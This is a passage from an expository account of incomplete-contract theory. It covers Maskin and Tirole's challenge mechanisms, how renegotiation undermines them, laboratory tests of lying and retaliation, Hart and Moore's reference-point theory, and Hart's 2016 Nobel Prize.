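Hart describes a version for the coal mine. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the manager's true cost is 10 and the contract promises her 20 plus half of her reported cost. An honest report brings her 25, a profit of 15. If she cut her cost by 2, her pay would fall by only 1, so she would keep half the saving, much as she might if she owned the mine. But if she falsely reports a cost of 16, she receives 28 and makes a profit of 18. The clause deals with this lie as follows:

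1. The manager reports a cost of 16.
2. The company either pays her 28 or challenges her by naming another figure, in this case 10.
3. If the company challenges, the manager pays a fine of 100 to a third party. She then chooses whether to supply the coal at 13, halfway between the two figures.
4. If she supplies it, the company collects 100 from the third party. If she refuses, the company pays the third party 100.

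A manager whose cost was really 16 would lose 3 by supplying at 13, so a manager who supplies at that price has exposed her own lie. The same test protects an honest manager from a false challenge:

| | Test price | Manager's best choice | Result for the manager | Result for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She reports 16, and the company names 10 | 13 | Supply, for a profit of 3 | Loses 97 | Gets the coal for 13 and collects 100 |
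| She reports 10, and the company names 4 | 7 | Refuse, to avoid a loss of 3 | Loses 100 | Gets no coal and pays 100 |

The company therefore challenges lies and accepts honest reports. The manager foresees this and reports 10, and nobody pays a fine. An honest manager would still lose 100 if the company challenged her by mistake, so she has to be confident that the company is rational too.

Maskin uses the same method when both sides invest. The seller's research raises the good's value to the buyer, v, and the buyer develops an input that lowers the seller's cost, c. After both have reported honestly, the buyer pays

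p = v + c + k

where k is a fixed (negative) sum. If the seller's research raises the value by 10, the price rises by 10, so he keeps the full return. If the buyer's input lowers the cost by 5, the price falls by 5, and she keeps the full return too. Both therefore invest the efficient amount, without the trade-off that ownership involves in the 1986 model.

Such mechanisms look absurdly complicated, but Maskin and Tirole show that the parties would rarely have to go through the whole procedure. One side can propose a single action, and the other accepts because it knows that the full procedure would give it no more. Maskin and Tirole use the mechanisms to find out what rational people could achieve, and do not recommend them for actual use. This is a fair answer to the charge of being unrealistic, because anyone who assumes full rationality has to explain why the parties would overlook a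 profitable contract, even an odd one.

### How renegotiation undoes the contract

The mechanism works only if the parties carry out its punishments. Suppose the manager has lied and the company has correctly challenged her. She is supposed to supply the coal at 13 and make a profit of 3. If she refuses, the company owes an outsider a fine of 100, but she and the company can agree to cancel the fine and split the money saved, which might give her 50. She therefore refuses, and the challenge fails even though it was justified. A company that foresees this will not challenge her, so she can safely lie.

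Tirole's example of a research unit shows how much damage renegotiation can do. The unit has no money, and its hidden effort determines the chance of an innovation worth 100 to a user. Nobody can describe the innovation in advance. The user may want to promise the unit 80 to encourage more effort. Without renegotiation, a simple contract achieves this. The unit describes the innovation after finding it, and the user either pays 80 for it or rejects it and pays nothing. Since the innovation is worth 100, the user pays.

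If the parties can renegotiate, the user rejects the technique as though it were useless and then bargains for it, paying only 50 with an equal split. A promised price of 30 also fails, because the inventor offers something useless, which the user has to reject, and then sells the real innovation for 50.

More elaborate contracts can hold the inventor's reward below 50, but Tirole proves that none can raise it above 50. The user can always behave as if there had been no innovation. He then either receives the innovation under the contract, worth 100, or bargains for it and gains 50. Let b₁ be the user's payoff when there is an innovation and b₀ his payoff when there is none. The contract also has to stop an inventor who has found nothing from claiming payment for a discovery, and together these requirements give

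b₁ ≥ b₀ + 50

Without an innovation there is nothing to share, and neither side can end up with a loss, so b₀ is zero. The user therefore gets at least 50 of the 100, and the inventor at most 50. Adding a third party does not change this limit.

The inventor can get the same 50 by owning whatever he discovers, since the user then has to buy it from him. If the user owns it, the inventor gets nothing, and a lottery over ownership can give him any average payoff between 0 and 50. In this example, the parties therefore lose nothing by using ownership instead of a cleverer contract. This is because they can renegotiate and the contract cannot describe the innovation. If the contract could describe it and a court could recognise it, the contract could require the user to take it for 80, leaving nothing to renegotiate.

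### Segal, and Hart and Moore

The inventor's effort benefits the other party, which makes it especially hard to protect. *Complexity and Renegotiation* (Segal, 1999) obtained a similar result for investments that benefit the investor himself. In its model, a buyer and a seller can trade any of n goods, but only one will turn out to be worth trading. The others will be useless to the buyer or needlessly expensive to make. As n grows, the outcome under the best contract approaches the outcome with no contract. With a thousand equally likely goods, a contract that names one will almost certainly name the wrong one, and the parties will have to bargain anyway. They could agree to report the right good later, but they could also renegotiate any penalty for a false report.

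In *Foundations of incomplete contracts*, Hart and Moore (1998) answered Maskin and Tirole with a model that leads to the same conclusion. In both models, the parties could write a perfectly efficient contract if they could rule out renegotiation, but when they can't, contracts are of little or no use and ownership matters again.

This defence changes the theory's explanation of why contracts fail. The parties in Segal's main model can describe every good in advance but do not know which one they will want. The gaps in their contract therefore come from complexity and renegotiation, and the model does not need to assume that goods are indescribable. According to Hart, the result assumes that both parties are risk-neutral, that they cannot use third parties, and that they can always renegotiate after completing any procedure in the contract.

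The result also depends on how one models renegotiation. *Simple Efficient Contracts in Complex Environments* (Evans 2005) treats it as bargaining that can go on indefinitely, in a setting that includes Segal's model. The contract lets one party set the terms of trade and gives the other a permanent option to trade on those terms. The bargaining can then end in several ways, and the parties can use the threat of a bad outcome to enforce efficient investment. Evans shows that an efficient outcome generally exists, but there are others, so the parties still have to expect the efficient one.

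### Fines by lottery

Maskin and Tirole attacked the assumption that the parties are risk-neutral. Somebody has to receive an ordinary fine. If the other party receives it, he has a reason to make a valid challenge fail, and if an outsider does, the parties will cancel it. Maskin's solution replaces the fine with a coin toss. A challenger whose challenge fails either pays the other party a very large sum, g, or receives g from him. If the challenger is risk-averse, a large enough g deters him as much as any fine would. The average payment is zero, so the other party gains nothing from the toss if he is risk-neutral.

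The parties might renegotiate the coin toss before it takes place. If the challenge is valid, neither expects a toss, and the challenger would refuse to cancel it because the threat of one protects her. If the challenge is false, both expect the toss and will agree to cancel it, but she has to pay for the cancellation, and if g is large enough, the price deters her from making a false challenge. Hart objected that she could buy insurance against the toss. Maskin and Tirole replied that the parties could keep the details of the randomising device secret. Maskin suggests a computer that draws the result as soon as someone presses the key for a failed challenge.

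Under this scheme, even slight risk aversion restores the irrelevance result in the kind of model that Segal, Hart and Moore used. This seriously weakens their defence, because few people are exactly risk-neutral. But the proof assumes that the parties can pay any amount, and the less they dislike risk, the larger the stake has to be. Maskin and Tirole conjecture, but do not prove, that small penalties would also work. The scheme would not work for Tirole's penniless inventor, who could not pay if he lost the toss.

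### Could the parties forbid renegotiation?

Maskin and Tirole also doubted that rational people have to accept renegotiation. Some legal arrangements, such as irrevocable trusts, already rule out later changes. Two firms could register their contract publicly and carry out its procedures before an arbitrator. They could also add a clause that voids any second contract and makes either firm pay the other a large penalty if the other produces evidence of one. Each firm would then have a reason to report a second contract, so neither would dare to sign one.

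Hart pointed out that the firms might get round such a clause by trading through a middleman. Maskin and Tirole answered that the contract could also ban dealings with third parties, with the ban applying only after someone had departed from the agreed procedure so that it would not block legitimate business.

Tirole sets out the dispute as a dialogue between two imaginary theorists. The defender of incomplete contracts doubts that a court would enforce a ban on renegotiation, since a voluntary trade makes both parties better off. The defender adds that a court might be unable to distinguish the forbidden trade from other useful trades that nobody had foreseen. The critic replies that courts care about their reputation and often do things that are wasteful after the event, such as sending people to prison. In the critic's view, anyone who assumes that courts will enforce the original contract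 should also assume that they will enforce a clause against changing it. The defender answers that this requires a single court system, or at least an effective agreement that no other court or arbitrator will recognise a second deal.

The critic is right that the theory must explain why courts can enforce one clause and not the other. But the penalty clause would be hard for a judge to enforce, because it would mean awarding a large sum to someone for reporting a trade that he had agreed to and profited from. Maskin and Tirole concede that renegotiation is widespread in practice and say only that nobody has yet explained it in terms of rational behaviour.

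Hart himself calls the defence's three assumptions strong and says he does not feel very comfortable with them. If they described the world accurately, he would expect at least some firms to have tried challenge mechanisms or assigned bargaining power by contract. He knows of no examples of challenge mechanisms and few of bargaining power assigned by contract.

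## Experiments, fairness and the 2016 Nobel Prize

Nobody uses challenge mechanisms, and Hart doubts that this is because judges might not understand such clauses or might refuse to enforce them. He argues that there are many clever judges, and that if the clauses solved a real problem, he would expect some judges to have accepted them in the eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole's article. He concludes that the parties themselves are not fully rational. Other economists examined the mechanisms more closely, first in theory and then in the laboratory.

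### A little doubt

The proof that a challenge mechanism works assumes that both parties know the facts and that each knows the other knows them. In *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012) showed that even slight uncertainty can lead the parties to lie.

In their example, a good is worth either 14 or 10 to the buyer, and the contract is meant to make him pay exactly that value. If he announces 14, he pays 14. If he announces 10, the seller can accept 10 or challenge him. A challenged buyer pays a fine of 9 and may then buy the good for 6. If he buys it, the seller receives the fine as well as the price. If he refuses, the seller also pays a fine of 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

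When both parties know the value, this works like the clause for the coal mine. If the good is worth 14, a challenged buyer gains 8 by buying it and an average of 7 from the coin toss. If it is worth 10, he gains 4 by buying it and an average of 5 from the toss. He therefore buys only if he has lied about the value.

Now suppose that the buyer and seller each have only a signal of the value. Both signals are almost always right, but the buyer's is more reliable. The buyer gets a high signal but announces 10, and the seller expects him to be honest. She also gets a high signal, but because she believes him, she infers that his signal was low and that hers was probably wrong. She does not challenge, and he pays 10 for a good that is almost certainly worth 14. The buyer does better by lying if the seller expects honesty, so honesty cannot be an equilibrium. No equilibrium comes close to the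 honest one, however accurate the signals become.

The result is even worse under a different kind of doubt, in which the low signal is usually right when the two disagree. There is then an equilibrium in which the buyer always announces 10 and the seller never challenges him. She expects him to treat a challenge as evidence that the good is worth only 10 and to refuse the good, leaving her with a fine.

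Aghion and colleagues proved that some tiny doubt will create a bad equilibrium in any such mechanism unless the rule it is meant to carry out is "Maskin monotonic". Under such a rule, an outcome chosen in one situation must also be chosen in another if nobody likes it less there, compared with the alternatives. When the good's value to a buyer rises from 10 to 14, buying it for 10 is no less attractive than before, so a monotonic rule would leave the price at 10. But rewarding a seller for improving the good requires a price that rises with its value.

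*Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, offers a partial reply. It argues that people typically know their own preferences better than anyone else does, and it considers only doubts consistent with this. This is a good objection to the second example, in which the seller's low signal can outweigh the buyer's own high one, but it does not help with the first, in which the buyer is already better informed.

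Aghion and colleagues show that asset ownership can also help when one side has private information after investing. The parties can do better if the seller can take her business elsewhere, and owning an asset is one way for her to have that option.

### Lies in the laboratory

Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, tested a mechanism of this type on 348 students at the University of Melbourne in 2009. A buyer and a seller could trade a container worth either 70 or 20 to the buyer. The buyer announced a value and paid half of it unless the seller challenged him. If she did, he paid a fine of 25 and could buy the container for 5 more than the value he had announced. If he bought it, the seller received the price and the fine. If he refused, she also paid 25 and no trade took place.

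The students played twenty rounds, changing partners each time. In ten of the rounds, both sides knew the value for certain. When the container was worth 70, the buyer's gain was as follows, provided he responded sensibly to a challenge:

| Buyer announces | Seller accepts | Seller challenges |
|---|---|---|
| 70 (the truth) | 35 | −25 |
| 20 (a lie) | 60 | 20 |

The later stages went almost exactly as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged 93.4 per cent of lies and only 4.1 per cent of truthful announcements of 70, and buyers who had lied accepted the second offer more than 90 per cent of the time. Yet buyers with a container worth 70 lied 30.8 per cent of the time, although lying cost them money on average.

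Many of these buyers seem to have feared that the seller would challenge a truthful report. In a follow-up with 90 people, the experimenters paid buyers to predict accurately what sellers would do. On average, buyers put the chance of a challenge at 30.4 per cent after the truth and 58.7 per cent after a lie. Sellers actually challenged 9.1 per cent of truthful reports and 85.0 per cent of lies. Given the payoffs in the table, a buyer with the average beliefs would expect to gain about 17 by telling the truth and 37 by lying. At the sellers' actual rates, he would gain about 30 by telling the truth and 26 by lying.

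Most buyers who told the truth also believed that lying would earn them more. The experimenters infer that much of the honesty came from a dislike of lying and had little to do with the fines. Experience did not correct these beliefs for everyone, because a buyer who lies in every round never finds out what happens when he tells the truth. At the end of the follow-up, which ran for 30 or 40 rounds, buyers were still lying close to 40 per cent of the time.

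In the other ten rounds, each side drew a ball from the container, and its colour indicated the value correctly only 95 or 90 per cent of the time. Buyers who drew the high-value colour lied in 45.9 per cent of cases when the draw was 95 per cent reliable and in 52.2 per cent when it was 90 per cent reliable. In separate sessions with a 99 per cent reliable draw, they lied roughly as often as with a 95 per cent reliable one.

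A simpler mechanism, in which sellers could not challenge an announcement of 70, worked much better. Lying fell to 7.1 per cent among buyers who knew the value and had already played ten rounds with doubtful information. This is good evidence that fear of a false challenge caused many of the earlier lies. But the simpler mechanism cannot handle contracts in which both sides have something to report, and buyers in comparable rounds with a 90 per cent reliable draw still lied 27.0 per cent of the time.

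Maskin suggested to the experimenters that people who design their own contract would discuss beforehand how to use it, which might remove the fear. The students had no such discussion, so the experiment did not test this possibility. Talking beforehand could reassure buyers that the sellers are rational, but it would not make uncertain information certain.

### Retaliation

The Melbourne experimenters chose their numbers to make revenge expensive. A buyer whom the seller has caught lying can still hurt her by refusing the second offer. He then gives up his gain from buying, and she loses the price and the buyer's fine and has to pay a fine herself. For each dollar that she loses, he gives up

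(v − p) / (p + F_b + F_s)

where v is what the good is worth to him, p is the price in the second offer, and F_b and F_s are the two fines. In Melbourne this came to 45/75, or 60 cents. If both fines had been 100 instead of 25, it would have been only 20 cents. Large fines are supposed to make people behave, but they also make revenge cheap.

Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, found that buyers retaliated against justified challenges. Estimates from their data suggest that buyers would give up between 17 and 46 cents to destroy a dollar of the seller's money. A seller who expects retaliation has good reason not to challenge a lie, and a buyer who expects no challenge has good reason to lie. In their *Online Appendix*, they prove that every mechanism of this standard type in which the price is meant to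 depend on the value can fail in this way if buyers are vengeful enough and sellers are not.

Fehr and colleagues then changed the mechanism to make use of resentment. Its main weakness was that sellers were reluctant to challenge lies, so the new rules made them feel aggrieved exactly when they ought to challenge. A seller who is angry enough will challenge a liar even if she expects him to retaliate. The new mechanism produced high rates of honesty and efficient trade in the laboratory, although Fehr and colleagues show that it is not better than the old one in every theoretical respect.

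This success makes it harder to argue that challenge mechanisms can never work. But the designers had data on how their subjects reacted to the first version, whereas two companies writing a contract would have to guess how resentful their managers will be years later.

### Contracts as reference points

Hart and Moore had already made resentment the basis of a new theory in 2008. Hart recalls that they wanted a theory that was not open to Maskin and Tirole's critique. They also wanted to explain why parties do not assign bargaining power by contract, and to allow for the waste after signing that Williamson had always emphasised.

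Hart and Moore drew on experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Players often refuse small offers, even though accepting would leave them better off. In Hart and Moore's theory, a disappointed party accepts the offer but takes revenge by shading, which means performing worse than he could while staying within the letter of the contract. A seller might deliver slightly poorer goods, and a buyer might withhold information that would help the seller.

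In the model, people judge fairness by the contract. They sign it while they can still choose among many partners, so neither blames the other for its terms. Later, when they depend on each other, each feels entitled to the best outcome the contract allows without making the other refuse to trade. A party who receives less is aggrieved by the shortfall and shades until the other loses a fraction θ of it. He loses nothing by shading, and no contract can forbid it.

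Suppose a good is worth 20 to the buyer and costs the seller 10, and the contract lets the buyer make the only offer. The buyer offers just over 10. The seller feels entitled to 20, so her grievance is about 10, and if θ is one half, her shading costs him about 5. He will not raise the offer, because each extra dollar would reduce his loss from shading by only 50 cents. A contract that fixed the price at 10 from the start would avoid this loss, because the buyer would have no later choice for her to resent.

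A fixed price is less attractive when costs are uncertain. Suppose the cost will be 16 with probability π and 10 otherwise. Both sides will see the cost, but no court can verify it, and either side can refuse to trade. The seller has no money of her own, and for now the parties cannot renegotiate. The buyer can choose between two contracts:

| | Cost is 10 | Cost is 16 |
|---|---|---|
| **Price range of 10 to 16, buyer chooses** | He pays 10, she shades by 6θ, and he gains 10 − 6θ | He pays 16 and gains 4 |
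| **Fixed price of 10** | He pays 10 and gains 10 | She refuses to trade, and he gains 0 |

The fixed price is better for him if

10(1 − π) > (10 − 6θ)(1 − π) + 4π

Subtracting 10(1 − π) from both sides and rearranging gives 6θ(1 − π) > 4π, or

π < 3θ / (2 + 3θ)

If θ is one half, the fixed price is better for the buyer whenever the probability of a high cost is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent. He then knowingly signs a contract under which a trade worth 4 will sometimes fail. A fixed price of 16 would guarantee trade without grievance, but the seller would earn 6 whenever her cost was low. If she had money, he could charge her for this expected profit in advance and the problem would disappear.

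In this theory, a cleverer mechanism does not avoid the problem, because any clause that leaves one party a choice can leave another disappointed. The theory also suggests why employers set a wage in advance and keep the right to assign tasks. The worker may resent the choice of task, but the two sides do not also quarrel about pay. Ownership still matters because it affects how much each side can feel entitled to and what happens when a trade fails.

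### Testing the theory

Ernst Fehr, Hart and Christian Zehnder tested these ideas in an experiment published in 2011. In Hart's simplified account, which uses the figures above, each buyer met two sellers and chose either a fixed price or a flexible range with an upper limit of 16. The sellers then competed in an auction in which the price started at 10 and rose until one accepted, usually close to 10. After the cost became known, a buyer with a flexible contract chose a price within the range. The seller could then shade, at a small cost to herself and a large cost to the buyer.

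Purely selfish sellers would never pay to shade, so buyers would always choose the flexible contract, which allows trade at either cost. But buyers chose the fixed price a significant fraction of the time, and they earned more with it. Sellers rarely shaded under the fixed price but shaded considerably under flexible contracts, even though buyers with those contracts paid more than 10 when the cost was low.

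The last result is the most persuasive. If sellers simply resented low profits, they should have shaded most under the fixed price, which left them with almost nothing. They seem to have accepted a low price that came from competition and resented a somewhat higher one that the buyer chose.

In a 2015 follow-up, the same economists let buyers explain in advance how they would set the price. This made flexible contracts work better, but fixed prices were still better at avoiding resentment. They also allowed renegotiation, which helped fixed-price contracts because buyers could offer more when the cost turned out to be high. Some sellers then shaded because they did not get the full 20. In a somewhat different experiment, Jordi Brandts, Matthew Ellman and Gary Charness found that flexible contracts did better than fixed ones once people could talk freely after signing. Since business partners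 usually can talk, this finding significantly limits the case for fixed prices.

### Too many kinds of irrationality

Hart admits that there is one way to model rationality and perhaps infinitely many ways to model irrationality. Many economists therefore prefer to keep assuming rationality, even if that means explaining less. Hart sees no alternative to dropping the assumption.

In his own example, which contract is better depends on this choice. Hart and Moore assume that the seller feels entitled to 16, the top of the range. If she felt entitled only to the midpoint, 13, her grievance would be 3 instead of 6. With θ at one half, the fixed price would then be better only if the probability of a high cost was below 3/11 (about 27 per cent). If she expected to get 10 and felt entitled to no more, the flexible contract would always be better. In their work on retaliation, Fehr and colleagues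 use a different standard, the payoff that the mechanism is supposed to deliver. Fabian Herweg and Klaus Schmidt instead assume that people weigh losses relative to the original contract more heavily than gains, which can also make worthwhile renegotiations fail.

The experiments rule out some possibilities, such as sellers who care only about money, but they do not yet single out one theory of what people feel entitled to. Economists need such a theory to predict which contract people will sign.

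### The 2016 prize

Hart shared the 2016 prize equally with Bengt Holmström, a Finnish economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, "for their contributions to contract theory". Holmström's best-known work concerns complete contracts with workers whose effort is hidden. His informativeness principle of 1979, which Steven Shavell discovered independently, is that pay should depend on every outcome that provides information about effort. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) gives the example of a manager whose pay depends on her company's share price. It is better to base her pay on how that price compares with those of similar companies, because this avoids rewarding her for a boom that raised share prices across the industry.

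Holmström later studied cases in which performance pay does harm. In 1991, he and Paul Milgrom showed that if an employer can measure only some of a job's tasks, strong incentives may lead the worker to neglect the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend too little time teaching independent thinking, so a fixed salary may be better. There is a similar problem with Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's contractor, who saves money by hiring worse prison guards.

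The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2016* credited Hart with explaining who should have the right to decide when a contract does not cover a situation. The reason it gave for such gaps was that no contract can specify every eventuality. Maskin and Tirole had accepted that premise but denied that it was enough to make ownership matter.

The committee also singled out his work on finance. A lender cannot list in a contract everything a manager might do with the money, so the two sides must divide control. Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton showed in 1992 that it can be best for the manager to keep control while the company does well and for the investor to take over when it does badly. Hart cites Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg's study of start-ups, which found that venture capitalists often write such terms into their contracts. For example, an investor may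 gain control of the board if earnings fall below a set level.

Hart and Moore used the same approach to explain ordinary debt. Suppose a manager owes $80 now but has only $40. Her company's assets will earn $100 next year if she keeps them, or the lender can seize them and sell them today for $60. The two would have more in total if she kept the assets, but next year she could pocket the whole $100, so the lender cannot rely on a promise to share it and sells them now. This explains why lenders want collateral, and why they sometimes close businesses that would be worth more if they kept running.

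Hart used the lecture to assess the project he and Grossman had begun in 1983, which was to build a formal theory of the limits of contracts and the boundaries of firms. He reported "only partial success". Economists still had no workable theory of incomplete contracts that most of them accepted, and he thought they might never have one if progress requires giving up the assumption of rationality.
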